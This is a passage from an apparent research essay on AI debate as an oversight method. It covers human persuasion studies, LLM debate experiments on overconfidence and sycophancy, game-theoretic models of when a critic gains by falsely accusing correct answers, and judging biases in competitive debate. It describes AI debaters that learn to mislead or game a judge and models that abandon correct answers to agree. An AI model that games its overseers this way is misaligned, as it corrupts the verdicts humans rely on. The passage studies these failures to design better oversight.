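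The successful arguments were longer, used calmer words and included more links to outside sources. For their length, they shared fewer content words with the original post, which may mean they introduced something new. The differences in calmness and links remained when the researchers cut both opening comments to the same length. The study is observational, so it can't show that calm wording caused anyone to change their mind.

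Challengers almost never won a delta in long exchanges. Those who replied five times to the same poster won one about once in 3,000 attempts, and none of the 129 who replied six or more times did. Posters who are open to persuasion tend to concede early, which leaves the stubborn ones in the long exchanges, so these low rates don't show that the later replies did harm. But they suggest that extra rounds add little when both sides have stopped conceding anything.

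A challenger on this forum has to persuade the opponent, and insulting them is a bad way to do that. Debaters in an oversight debate have to persuade a judge instead, so they may gain by discrediting each other.

### Whether counter-accusation moves an audience

Experiments on international disputes come closer to this arrangement because they measure how onlookers react. Chow and Levin (2024) tested whataboutism, in which a government answers criticism by accusing its critic of similar faults. In their main experiment, 2,452 American adults read two invented news stories. In one, a foreign country secretly funded a candidate in a French election, and in the other it mistreated refugees. In both, the United States criticised the country and threatened to punish it. The country then made no comment, denied the charge or accused the United States of wrongdoing.

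The counter-accusation worked best when it concerned similar and recent behaviour, lowering approval of the American criticism by 18 percentage points and support for sanctions by 10, compared with no comment. Citing similar behaviour from decades ago lowered them by 13 and 9 points. An unrelated charge, that the United States had tortured terrorism suspects, lowered approval by 7 points and had no clear effect on support for sanctions. The effects were similar whether Russia or Germany made the charge.

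Respondents therefore discounted weak comparisons, much as Aikin's conditions of similarity and recency require. They were also reacting to charges that the stories described as confirmed by independent fact-checkers. The questions were about whether America should criticise and punish, and hypocrisy is arguably relevant to that. Chow and Levin did not ask whether the country had done what America accused it of, which is the kind of question a debate judge has to answer.

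A second experiment, with 3,200 people, tested replies from the American government. In the election story, none of the replies made a measurable difference. In the refugee story, approval recovered by 11 points when the government said the United States had already improved its treatment of refugees, and by 8 when it described the country's wider record of helping them. Dismissing the charge as a distraction didn't clearly help in either story, which suggests that a debater may not be able to answer a counter-accusation just by calling it irrelevant.

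Chow and Levin also describe two small earlier experiments by other researchers. Participants generally rated "you too" replies as more reasonable than other personal attacks, but less reasonable than replies that addressed the argument. The ratings differed for political and personal topics but not for scientific ones.

Kohama, Inamasu and Tago (2017), in *To Denounce, or Not To Denounce*, told 2,059 people in Japan about a near miss between fighter jets from two unnamed countries, and varied what both countries said about it. Each country either made no comment, justified its own flight as legitimate, or denounced the other's as "extremely dangerous and abnormal". Participants rated their support for each country from 1 (oppose) to 4 (support). The table shows the average support for a country, depending on its own message and its rival's. Where both countries sent the same kind of message,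 the figure is the average for the two.

| Country's own message | Rival makes no comment | Rival justifies itself | Rival denounces the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comment | 1.58 | 1.60 | 1.47 |
| Justifies itself | 2.57 | 2.11 | 1.80 |
| Denounces its rival | 3.05 | 2.89 | 2.16 |

Denouncing the rival earned a country the most support whatever the rival did. A country that its rival had denounced scored 2.16 by denouncing the rival in return and 1.80 by justifying itself. The scenario gave no evidence about which country was at fault, so when only one country accused the other, its support came from the accusation itself. This supports the assumption behind the invented table of winning rates in the first section, that an unanswered accusation impresses a judge more than it should.

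Kohama and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if both had held back. Their figures only partly fit this comparison, because two countries that denounced each other scored no worse than two that justified themselves, and better than two that kept quiet.

The audience found it harder to choose when both countries used the same kind of message. When both justified themselves or both denounced each other, 40% of answers were "don't know", compared with 18% when the messages differed and 32% when both countries were silent. The 40% combines mutual justification and mutual denunciation, so the similarity of the messages may matter more than their hostility. "Don't know" was also the sensible answer, because the participants had so little information.

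The researchers repeated the experiment in the United States and South Korea with about 2,000 people in each, naming the countries as China and Japan. Denouncing a rival again raised support when the rival stayed silent, but neither side gained when both denounced each other. Justification was less reliable, helping Japan among Americans and China among South Koreans, perhaps because each audience already preferred that country.

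The experiment closest to reductio escalation concerns the straw man, which misstates an opponent's position. In *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (Younis, 2026), participants read exchanges between two speakers about giving to charity and rated speakers who misrepresented the opposition as less trustworthy and less reasonable. This is somewhat reassuring, but a misstatement in a short exchange about an everyday subject is probably easier to spot than a missing premise in a technical debate.

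### Models that grow more confident as they argue

Language models without debate training rarely insult anyone unprompted, so researchers have looked at other signs that a debate isn't working. For *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates on policy questions between ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. Each side gave three speeches. After every speech, each model privately stated its chance of winning.

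Only one side can win a debate, so over many debates, accurate estimates of one's own chance of winning should average 50%. The models' average estimate began at 72.9% and rose to 83.3% by the last speech. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished with estimates of 75% or more.

Some of the models were better than others, which might explain part of the overconfidence, so Prasad and Nguyen also had each model debate a copy of itself. Confidence still rose, from 64.1% to 75.2%. Even when they told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, confidence rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. People also tend to start out overconfident. In an earlier study, American college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average, though their estimates varied far more than the models' did. Prasad and Nguyen had no human figures for how confidence changes during a debate.

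The models' confidence rose less, from 67% to 70%, when the researchers asked them to think about why their opponent might win as well as why they themselves would.

A debater who expects to win has little reason to withdraw a claim, and without withdrawals the disagreement can't narrow. Growing confidence is not itself one of the three patterns, though, and these models were betting that they would win, which is different from believing that they were right. Prasad and Nguyen couldn't check whether the confident models argued worse, because the questions had no agreed answers and their jury of AI judges sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. The models are also several generations old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

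### Models that agree too soon

Other experiments find nearly the opposite problem, in which a model gives up a correct answer because another model disagrees. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, using two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models answered multiple-choice questions, read each other's answers as "additional advice" and answered again, for five rounds. Nobody assigned them a side or rewarded them for winning.

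The researchers measured how often groups of models failed to all end on the correct answer when they began by disagreeing and at least one of them was right. With two models and no judge, this happened in 55–63% of cases on a test of specialist knowledge and 80–86% on a test of common sense. These figures overstate how often models gave in, because they include groups still disagreeing at the end. Adding a third model lowered the failure rates to 27–37% on the specialist test and 43–52% on the common-sense test.

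When a judge model chose between two debaters' answers, the failure rate fell to between 36% and 46% across both tests. Some of that improvement comes from how the researchers count failures, since a judge has to choose and can't leave a disagreement open. If one of the two answers is right, a coin toss would fail 50% of the time, so the judge did only modestly better than chance on the questions where the debaters had disagreed.

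Yao and colleagues blame sycophancy, the tendency to agree too readily. In the common-sense test, debaters tended to abandon more correct answers in settings where they echoed each other more, with a correlation of 0.90. This is weaker evidence than the high correlation suggests, because the two measures overlap. A separate model scored echoing by looking for answers that changed to match another model's without independent reasoning, and a debater that drops a correct answer for its opponent's wrong one will usually fit that description.

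They also instructed the models to be more or less agreeable. Accuracy was generally worst when both debaters were very agreeable and often best when an agreeable debater was paired with a stubborn one, but the best and worst combinations differed by at most about 6 percentage points.

*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) similarly reports that copies of one model do better when each corrects its own work alone than when they debate without guidance. It attributes the difference partly to conformity, and also to the disruptive effect of extra text and the failure of methods for combining the answers.

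Models can be both overconfident and too easily persuaded. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect. The researchers told them to be confident, and their stated confidence never fell below 60%. Yet they were more likely to give in when their opponent was more confident, and after switching they often became surer of the new answer than they had been of the old one.

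The instructions probably explain much of the difference between these results. Prasad and Nguyen gave each model a side to defend and asked how likely it was to win, while Yao and colleagues asked the models for the right answer and offered them advice. An oversight debate is more like the first set-up, but a proposer that gives in to a false objection would do as much damage as one that never concedes.

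### Choosing a baseline for a trained debater

Rates from forums are a poor benchmark for AI debate. Forum users have no judge to impress, can change the subject or leave, and get no reward for beating an opponent. Change My View users can earn deltas, which are a small reward, but only the person they are arguing with can give the ones that Tan and colleagues count. Attacks are therefore less useful there than they could be in front of a judge.

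The range is also too wide to use as a threshold. Two hundred debates of eight turns each would contain about three personal attacks at the Change My View rate and about 500 at the CreateDebate rate.

These studies don't give even a rough figure for how often people shift goalposts or escalate a reductio. A delta records that someone openly changed their mind, but a goalpost shift is a silent change and leaves no such record. Habernal and colleagues list phrases in which people reinterpret an opponent's position, but they don't report how common these reinterpretations are or how many were unfair.

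The best baseline is the same model before debate training, with the same instructions, questions and judge. Coders should label both sets of transcripts without knowing which is which. They should also record separately how often a debater makes an unsupported accusation right after receiving one and how often it does so otherwise.

Suppose that before training, a model makes such accusations in 4% of ordinary turns and 10% of turns that follow an accusation. After training, the figures are 5% and 60%. If few turns follow an accusation, the overall rate will barely rise, even though the model now answers most accusations with one of its own.

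## Working out when false accusation pays

A critic that learns from its reward will start accusing correct proposers if accusing them wins more debates than conceding does. Whether it wins more depends on how the judge reacts to accusations, and a sensible judge's reaction depends on how often the critic's accusations are true. A small model with invented numbers illustrates the result.

### Accusations the judge cannot check

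Suppose 30% of a proposer's answers are wrong. The critic knows which ones, and either accuses the proposer of a mistake or stays silent. The judge can't check the accusation, and rejects an answer only when it seems more likely wrong than right.

A fairly honest critic accuses 90% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. If 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong, that makes 270 true accusations and 70 false ones, so an accusation raises the probability of error from 30% to about 79% (270 / 340). Silence lowers it to about 5% (30 / 660). The judge rejects the accused answers, accepts the rest, and decides correctly 900 times.

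This can't last if the critic earns its reward when the judge rejects an answer. The critic lost on each of the 630 right answers it didn't accuse, and would have won by accusing them. Once it learns to accuse every answer, an accusation leaves the probability that the answer is wrong at 30%.

| Critic | Judge | Answers rejected | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuses 90% of wrong and 10% of right answers | Believes accusations | 34% | 90% |
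| Accuses every answer | Believes accusations | 100% | 30% |
| Accuses every answer | Ignores accusations | 0% | 70% |

If developers freeze the judge model before training, it can get stuck in the middle row, where it does worse than it would with no critic. A judge who notices what is happening moves to the bottom row. The bottom row is a degenerate equilibrium because neither the critic nor the judge gains by changing first. It is like the equilibrium in which a verifier ignores its prover.

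Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. The idea comes from the theory of cheap talk, which began with *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) and studies messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and that nobody can verify. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) notes that revealing nothing is always an equilibrium in a cheap talk game.

Many cheap-talk games also have informative equilibria, but this one doesn't. In the MIT lecture *Cheap Talk*, Wolitzky (2024) points out that every equilibrium is uninformative if the sender always wants the receiver to do the same thing. The critic always wants a rejection. If one message made rejection more likely than another, the critic would send it every time, and the judge would learn nothing from it. The critic's messages can carry information only if its interests overlap at least a little with the judge's.

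A critic not yet trained on this reward can still be informative. When Elasky and colleagues ran debates with untrained debaters, most of the improvement in verdicts came from the critic's opening stance, and later rebuttals made no difference. The model predicts that a bare stance loses its meaning first in training. Kenton and colleagues' critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions.

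### Adding a second debater

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) models a debate in which each side argues for an assigned answer and the verdict sets both rewards. The rewards depend on what the debaters say, not on what is true, so the side that is wrong can say whatever it would have said if it were right. Babbling, in which the arguments reveal nothing about which answer is right, is therefore still an equilibrium with two debaters, whatever the judge does. In the worst equilibrium, even the best judge does no better than if it ignored the transcript.

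This result describes only the worst case, and Chen and colleagues accept that other researchers have observed informative debates. They also assume that the judge has already drawn every possible conclusion from the material it has. A debater therefore can't help by pointing out something the judge overlooked, which is much of what debate is for.

Chen and colleagues also rank competitive debate below collaborative debate, where both debaters earn a reward for giving the judge new information. But they compare the worst equilibrium of the competitive game with the best equilibrium of the collaborative one, so the ranking doesn't show that collaboration is better when both games are judged by the same kind of equilibrium. A developer would also have to know the right answers in order to compute the collaborative reward exactly. Chen and colleagues approximate it with instructions to the debaters,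 who may stop following them if trained on a different reward.

### Why only the judge loses

When both debaters in a zero-sum debate turn to accusation, their combined payoff does not change. In the first section's invented table of winning rates, the judge's accuracy falls from 90% to 50% when both switch, but each debate still has one winner and one loser.

Unlike people whose quarrel leaves them both worse off, these debaters have no reason to call a truce, because any truce that helped one of them would hurt the other by the same amount. A designer who wants them to avoid mutual accusation has to add a penalty that lowers one debater's reward without raising the other's.

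The debaters' win rates won't reveal the problem either. In self-play, each copy of the model is on the right side about half the time, so it wins about 50% of its debates whether the judge is 90% accurate or guessing. Win rates can also hold steady while both sides change their strategies. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched each version of the proposer against slightly earlier and later versions of the critic, a method called cross-play. This can show that a debater is still getting better at winning, but not whether it is presenting better evidence or getting better at misleading the judge.

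### Evidence the judge can check

The analysis is different if a debater can prove what it says. In a persuasion game, a sender can withhold information but can't lie, because the receiver can verify every message. Milgrom and Roberts (1985) studied such games with several senders in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, the main result, published in 1986, is that the receiver learns the whole truth if, whatever the truth is, at least one sender wants it known.

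A debate automatically meets that condition, because the critic wants the judge to know if the answer is wrong, and the proposer wants the judge to know if it is right. The same conflict of interest that makes cheap talk uninformative makes a persuasion game informative.

Suppose an accusation in the model counts only if the critic points to a fault that the judge can see. The critic can do this for 270 of the 300 wrong answers and for none of the right ones. The judge then decides correctly 970 times out of 1,000, and the critic gains nothing by accusing every answer. The 30 remaining errors are wrong answers whose faults the critic knows about but can't demonstrate.

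*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats persuasion games and cheap talk as the two ends of a continuum. Most oversight debates will fall between them, because a judge can check a cited document but not a debater's motives.

Even a rough idea of the truth can help a judge who can't check anything directly. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), a judge has to choose between an expert, who knows some quantity, and a quack, who doesn't. In one equilibrium, both babble and the judge chooses at random. But the judge also has an imprecise estimate of the quantity, and in the best equilibrium it gives extra credit to extreme claims, because a quack could otherwise look plausible by always saying something moderate. This is a reason not to treat an extreme claim in itself as a sign of bad faith, although the quack in this model is ignorant, while a dishonest debater may know the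 truth.

### When checkable evidence is not enough

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, asked how well debate works when the evidence is checkable but the debate is short. In their simplest game, a list of facts describes the world and the answer depends on some of them. The debaters take turns revealing one fact, up to N facts each. A debater scores if its answer is closer than its opponent's to the judge's final estimate. The debate is truth-promoting if optimal play always produces the true answer.

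Kovařík and Carey leave lies out of this game because the opponent could point to any lie, and the judge could then test and penalise it. The judge needs to be able to check only one fact per debate. Most of the game's protection against false accusations comes from assuming that the judge can do this, and a designer has to make that assumption true.

Even without lies, debate can fail. If the answer depends on no more than N facts, the debate is truth-promoting, because the honest debater can reveal them all alone. If it depends on even one more, the error can be as large as possible in the worst case. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause trouble, illustrated here with new examples:

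- One side may need more evidence than the other. Suppose a proposer says that all ten signatures on a petition are genuine, and the judge starts out thinking that each is as likely to be forged as genuine. If the proposer has time to verify only five, the judge will put the probability that all ten are genuine at 1 in 32, even if they are.
- The judge's opinion may not settle until the very end. If the question is whether the number of forged signatures is odd or even, checking nine of the ten still leaves the judge at 50%.
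- A misleading point may take longer to answer than to make. If a proposer has six turns, needs three to prove its answer, and needs two to clear up each objection, two objections are enough to stop it.

In the last case, which is the closest to false accusation, the critic raises a real problem but leaves out the fact that resolves it. Penalties for lying don't deter this because the objections are true, so a protocol also needs to limit how many objections a critic can raise or allow extra time for answering them.

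Kovařík and Carey suggest testing a debate by reversing the speaking order. If this changes the debaters' scores a lot, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. For example, if the judge's final estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.3 with one order and 0.7 with the other, at least one estimate must be off by 0.2 or more.

Passing the test proves much less. Suppose the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, so their strengths add up. One side has three arguments of strength 5 and the other has thirty of strength 1. All the evidence together favours the second side by 30 to 15. But if each side can make only three arguments, the judge hears 15 against 3 and decides for the wrong side, whatever order they speak in.

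### How large the penalty has to be

*Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) analyses two senders with opposed interests and finds that babbling is an equilibrium when misreporting carries no penalty, but not when it does. If the receiver ignored both senders, a lie would bring a penalty and no benefit, so both would tell the truth, and the receiver ought then to listen. In the model, a lie is penalised whether or not anyone notices it, but in a debate the designer has to catch lies in order to penalise them.

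Suppose a critic faces a correct answer, so it will lose if it stays silent. A false accusation persuades the judge with probability s, which is worth 1 to the critic. With probability c, the judge catches the lie and the critic pays a penalty P. On average, the accusation earns

s − cP

so it stops paying once P exceeds s/c. If false accusations persuade 40% of the time and the judge catches 25% of them, the penalty must exceed 0.4 / 0.25 = 1.6.

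That is more than the value of winning the debate. A rule that only makes a caught liar lose therefore won't deter this critic, who was going to lose anyway. If the judge catches only 10% of false accusations, the penalty has to exceed 4, and at 2% it has to exceed 20. More checking raises c and also lowers s, because fewer lies get through.

The judge doesn't have to check every accusation. If it checks a quarter of them at random and never makes a mistake, c is 0.25. But a real judge will sometimes punish a true accusation. Suppose true accusations persuade 60% of the time, and the judge wrongly punishes 10% of them. A true accusation then earns 0.6 − 0.1P on average, which is positive only if P is below 6. To deter false accusations but not true ones, the penalty therefore has to lie between 1.6 and 6. If the judge caught only 5% of false accusations, the lower limit would rise to 8, and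 no penalty could deter false accusations without deterring true ones.

The threshold of 1.6 also assumes that the critic knows the answer is right. A critic that isn't sure has more reason to accuse, and with a penalty just above 1.6 it will do so on almost any suspicion. With a penalty of 4, if the judge never punishes true accusations, a true one earns 0.6 on average and a false one loses 0.6. The critic then accuses only when it thinks the answer is more likely wrong than right, which is also when the judge would want to reject the answer.

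A designer should also keep the penalty separate from the verdict. A debater who invents an accusation may still be right about the answer, as the proposer was in the debate about the late bid. If the judge ruled against every debater who lied, the verdicts would reflect whether debaters argued honestly instead of whether their answers were correct.

### A regress of complaints

The calculation assumes that somebody can tell when an accusation is false. The opponent's complaints are not a reliable guide, because the opponent has as much reason to complain about true accusations as about false ones.

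Suppose the judge can't check complaints and upholds 40% of them whether or not they are justified. With a penalty of 1.6, the critic then loses 0.64 on average per complaint. To keep the game zero-sum, the proposer must gain what the critic loses, so it benefits from complaining about every accusation. A true accusation persuades the judge 60% of the time, which is worth 0.6 to the critic on average, so true accusations, like false ones, now leave the critic worse off. The critic does best to stay silent even when the answer is wrong, and the judge goes back to accepting every answer.

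The designer could add a penalty for false complaints, but then the critic would have a reason to complain about the complaint. For each new penalty, someone would have to decide whether the last complaint was true. Kovařík and Carey consider a separate debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, but warn that this may be harder to judge than the original question.

The regress stops as soon as the judge can check one of the claims. If the critic says that a quotation is missing from line 12 and the proposer says that the critic is lying, the judge can settle both claims by reading line 12. The judge has no comparable way to check an accusation like "the proposer is arguing in bad faith". Rules against false accusation therefore work only as well as the rules that make accusations specific enough to check.

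### Why a proposer can improve under constant attack

Developers who use debate only to train the proposer can manage with poor verdicts, as the first section showed, provided the reward gap is positive. If the judge accepts a fraction a of correct answers and b of wrong ones, a proposer that answers correctly a fraction q of the time earns, on average,

qa + (1 − q)b = b + q(a − b)

The reward gap, a − b, is therefore how fast the proposer's reward rises with its accuracy.

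A critic who attacks every answer may even widen the gap between how often the judge accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. Suppose a gullible judge working alone accepts 90% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones, but with the critic present accepts 50% and 10%. The critic makes the judge reject many more correct answers, but the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 40. If the proposer then raises its accuracy from 50% to 70%, its reward goes up by 8 points instead of 2.

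The gap can also remain if the critic's attacks carry no information. A judge who ignores them can still read the proposer's answer and check parts of it, and that alone may be enough to favour correct answers. Training will then work about as well as it would without a critic, with the same risk that the proposer learns to exploit the judge.

Experiments by the research group Arcadia Alignment bear on how much the critic's skill at attacking matters. The group had models write 50 solutions to each of 28 coding, proof and puzzle problems, and 50 critiques of each solution. It then simulated training by selecting the solutions that the judge scored highest. These were generally more accurate when the judge saw a critique than when it saw only the solution. Selecting the most damaging critiques, instead of using unselected ones, made no clear difference to accuracy. The group warns that its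 method could miss small effects. Selecting from existing critiques also won't uncover tricks that a critic would learn only through training.

A small gap between the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers is still a problem, because it makes the reward noisy. If one judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and another accepts 10% and 1%, training needs about 44 times as many independent verdicts from the second judge to tell a correct answer from a wrong one equally reliably. If the critic wins every debate, the gap is zero and the proposer learns nothing. The gap can even be negative, in which case training teaches the proposer to give wrong answers. This can happen, for instance, if correct solutions to hard problems look odd and are easier to ridicule than familiar mistakes.

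Developers should compare how often the judge accepts correct and wrong answers to the same question, because questions differ in difficulty. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. The proposer gets 90% of the easy ones right and 10% of the hard ones. The judge accepts 80% of answers to easy questions and 20% of answers to hard ones, whether or not they are correct. Across all the questions, the judge accepts 74% of correct answers and 26% of wrong ones. This 48-point gap comes entirely from the difference in difficulty. On any given question the gap is zero, so the proposer has no incentive to improve its answer.

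### Debaters that have to learn what convinces the judge

These calculations assume the debaters already know how the judge will react. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters who must learn this from one verdict at a time and never see the right answers. They find that a critic can do harm by attacking too little.

In the main example, the debaters face the same yes-or-no question in every round. The proposer can support its answer with a sound argument or a weak one. After the sound argument, the judge gives the right answer whatever the critic says. After the weak one, the judge adopts the critic's answer. The proposer starts with a random combination of answer and argument, keeps it as long as it wins, and tries another when it loses.

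Suppose the critic minimises its worst-case loss, meaning the number of rounds it loses against the toughest possible opponent. That opponent gives the right answer with the sound argument every time, so the critic's worst case is to lose every round, whatever it does. By this standard all strategies are equally good, including always agreeing with the proposer. But the proposer has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weak argument, and if the critic always agrees, the proposer wins with that combination in every round. Over 1,000 rounds, the proposer on average gives at least 250 wrong answers and loses at most 1.5 rounds.

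Regret is a better target because it counts only the losses the critic could have avoided, leaving out the rounds in which the proposer's case was unbeatable. A critic aiming for zero regret contests every answer. The proposer then loses with every bad combination, soon finds the good one, and gives at most 1.5 wrong answers on average.

The critic also contests everything in the model where it either accuses or stays silent, and there this makes its accusations meaningless. Here it does no harm, because the sound argument wins whatever the critic replies. Constant attack is useful to the extent that the judge can recognise a good defence.

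The example is a warning about guarantees based on worst-case loss, not a prediction of what training will do. A critic trained by reinforcement learning would probably not learn to always agree, since it would win some rounds by disagreeing. Minimising worst-case regret can also fail. In another of the paper's examples, debaters who do this can still be wrong in half of all rounds, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake.

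Lechner and colleagues also show that a judge's errors can multiply. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees an answer key with some mistakes, its error rate eventually falls to about the rate of mistakes in the key. With debate, even cooperating debaters may never get that low. For some problems, the number of wrong answers grows with the number of wrong verdicts times the number of mistakes the best learner would make with a perfect judge. If that learner would make ten mistakes, each wrong verdict can lead to several wrong answers. A judge who only occasionally falls for a false accusation could therefore train a proposer that is wrong much more often than the judge.

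## What competitive debate shows about judges and rules

American colleges have held debating contests since the nineteenth century. Organisers assign each team a side, a judge decides who argued better, and other teams copy whatever won. Lawyers have argued before judges for longer, but a court's verdict also decides a legal dispute. A tournament verdict only rewards the debaters, so tournaments are a closer comparison to AI training.

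The comparison has two limits. Most motions, the propositions that teams debate, concern policy or values and have no known answer, so researchers can measure whether judges agree with each other but not whether they are right. Also, a team that draws the weaker side has to make it look strong, while a debater in the 2018 game can choose the better answer.

This section covers three debate formats. In British Parliamentary debate, the format used at the world university championships, two teams of two argue for a motion and two argue against it, and the judges rank all four teams. In US policy debate, two teams argue about a government policy and rely heavily on quoted evidence. Lincoln-Douglas debate is one-on-one and became a national US high-school event in 1979.

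### How often judges agree

In the Monash Debating Review (2014), Eric Barnes and Matthew McPartlon compared expert and lay judges at a tournament for 16 of the world's best teams. About 16 leading judges decided 20 debates in panels. Forty university staff and students with no experience of competitive speaking received half an hour of instruction and also watched in panels of three. Every judge wrote down a ranking before discussing the debate.

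Barnes and McPartlon scored the disagreement within each panel from 0 (identical rankings) to 12. The second row of the table shows their averages converted into a figure that is easier to compare with a verdict between two debaters.

| | Experts | Lay judges | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average disagreement within a panel | 5.9 | 6.5 | 8.9 |
| How often two judges put the same team of a pair first | 67% | 64% | 51% |

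The difference between experts and lay judges could easily be due to chance. No expert panel started in full agreement, but that is a strict standard when four teams can be ranked in 24 ways. On about 30% of expert panels, the judges' initial rankings were far apart.

These figures don't show how accurate the judges were. If every pair of teams had a right order, and judges made mistakes independently and equally often, 67% agreement would mean each judge was right about 79% of the time, because 0.79² + 0.21² is about 0.67. But judges who all like confident speakers would also agree with each other, even if those speakers argued badly.

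Panels were more consistent after discussion. In five debates, two lay panels judged the same debate separately, and their final rankings agreed on about 87% of pairs. Five debates are too few to rely on, but we should expect pooling several opinions to improve consistency somewhat. But pooling removes only the errors that judges don't share. Kenton and colleagues sampled one judge model eight times per exchange, which reduced the noise in its verdicts but didn't remove any bias that affected every sample.

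Modest disagreements between judges can also change a tournament's outcome. Lay and expert panels usually ranked teams similarly, but if the lay panels had decided the results, two of the four finalists would have finished eighth and ninth.

The expert judges of the 2013 final of the main US college policy debate championship split three to two. In a ballot published by the National Debate Tournament (2013), one judge wrote that either team could have changed the vote substantially by spending another 30 to 45 seconds on one question. That judge decided largely by which team better restated its own position after the other had caricatured it.

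### Side, speaker and the judge's own opinions

In Barnes and McPartlon's data, the team that spoke last, the second team opposing the motion, tended to do best, and the team that spoke first tended to do worst. The same pattern appeared in seven earlier years of the tournament and in the 2014 world championship. It was stronger in lay judges' decisions than in experts', so it probably doesn't come from habits that experts pick up on the debating circuit.

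AI judges can favour a side too. Prasad and Nguyen wrote their debate topics to be balanced, but the side opposing the motion won 71.7% of the 60 debates judged by their AI jury. This was one reason they dropped the jury from their main analysis. The jury was unanimous in only 38.3% of the debates.

Tournaments deal with this by rotating teams through the speaking positions, so the advantages roughly cancel out in the final standings, but this doesn't correct any single verdict. Rotation may be enough for a developer who averages rewards over thousands of debates, but someone who needs one answer still needs the second, reversed debate that Irving and colleagues suggested.

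The speaker's identity also matters, although its effect is hard to separate from that of the speech's quality. In the Monash Debating Review (2013), Emma Pierson analysed 35,062 speaker scores from 14 university championships and found that men scored 1.2 points more per round than women. Men's greater experience explained part of the gap. No individual judge was clearly biased, but among 17 judges who worked at two championships, those who favoured one sex at the first tended to favour it at the second.

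Nguyễn (2021), in *Words Matter?*, analyzed 1,517 transcribed speeches and found that women scored 0.16 standard deviations lower than men and used slightly more hedges and fillers such as "um". Except for fillers, the study found no robust evidence that judges penalized women more than men for the same features. Nguyễn attributes most of the gap to differences in how men and women spoke, but notes that the standards may have evolved to reward what men do better. An "um" has no bearing on whether an argument is sound, so a judge who marks a speaker down for it is rewarding delivery.

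Judges may also favour debaters from their own part of the world. Falkenstien's *Rooting for the Home Team* examined knockout debates at two world championships, where half of the teams normally advance. When one team had at least two judges from its region and another had none, the first advanced 64% of the time and the second 20%. These figures come from only 50 results, and the gap may arise because strong regions produce both good teams and good judges. But a team with two experienced judges from its region had no advantage over a team with one, which counts against deliberate favouritism, since two judges could outvote one. Falkenstien suggests that a team suffers when nobody on the panel speaks up for it.

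The evidence on whether judges' opinions of the motion affect their decisions is older and conflicting. Scott (1954), in *The Objectivity of Debate Judges*, asked 44 American coaches which side they favoured, then examined their 158 decisions. Their opinions had no significant effect, but the sample was small enough to miss a moderate bias. If half of the decisions came from judges who favoured one side, that side would have had to win about 61% of that half for the result to be distinguishable from chance. *The "dirty slate"* (2005) found signs of political bias in both tournament results and a survey. Eusebius McKaiser, a former debater, argued in the Monash Debating Review (2009) that judges demand more proof for conservative positions on social questions, but he based this on experience rather than data.

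Research on judging is limited. *Inter-Judge Agreement*, a study of two American speech tournaments in 1990, reported that little had been written on the subject, and most of the later studies cited here cover only a few tournaments each.

### Very fast delivery

Debating organisations try to keep judges' opinions out of the verdict. WSDC's *Judge Training*, written for the world schools championships, tells judges to set aside their views on the motion and on specific arguments. Many judges in US policy debate go further and try to be a blank slate. They keep a written record of every argument, called a flow, and treat any argument that the other side doesn't answer as conceded. This protects debaters from a judge's prejudices, but it also stops the judge from rejecting a bad argument that nobody answered.

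Debaters responded by talking faster, a practice called spreading. Suppose a team makes an objection every 20 seconds, and each takes 40 seconds to answer. In four minutes the team makes 12 objections, and its opponents have time to answer six in their own four minutes. The other six count as conceded, even if they are weak. This rule worsens the problem Kovařík and Carey describe, of objections that take longer to answer than to make.

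Defenders of spreading believe that more arguments make a debate more educational and allow more nuanced positions, according to the encyclopedia article *Policy debate*. That may be true for students, but an objection that wins only because the opponent had no time to answer it does not help a judge find the right answer.

Requiring evidence didn't solve the problem. *flowsheet logic and notecard logic*, an essay on the forum LessWrong by someone who knew many serious policy debaters, describes how every claim needed a quotation from a published source. Even pointing out a fallacy was worthless without one. The rule rewarded teams for having a source, whether or not they showed that it was right or relevant.

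Some organisers tried changing the judges instead. According to its *Lay Judge Hints*, NEDA, an American college debating association, recruits judges from outside debate because tournaments too often rewarded jargon, aggression, rapid delivery and "strategic manipulation of issues". Under the 2026 rules for a competition run by the Reagan Foundation, judges are to act as the average American voter and lower the scores of debaters who use debate terminology.

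This probably does slow people down, since *Policy debate* notes that most debaters adjust their speed to the judge. But neither organisation reports a comparison of debates before and after the change. Founding a new format doesn't guarantee a lasting change either. Lincoln-Douglas was meant to have its own style, yet critics later complained that its debaters also spoke too fast for an educated listener to follow.

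Lay judges also have a drawback. *Not a judgement call*, an article opposing their use, argues that a judge has to keep track of who made each argument and who answered it, and that ordinary listeners don't. Barnes and McPartlon's lay judges agreed with each other nearly as much as experts did, but they watched British Parliamentary debates, which are meant for a general audience. So the results don't show how lay judges would cope with 12 objections in four minutes.

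### Chains of consequences that end in nuclear war

Policy debaters are notorious for claiming that almost any proposal will cause a nuclear war. A coach writing for the coaching company Ethos Debate describes a round about cooperating with China on a jellyfish problem. The proposing team claimed, unchallenged, that the jellyfish were causing mass starvation, and the opposing team then argued that the plan risked nuclear war.

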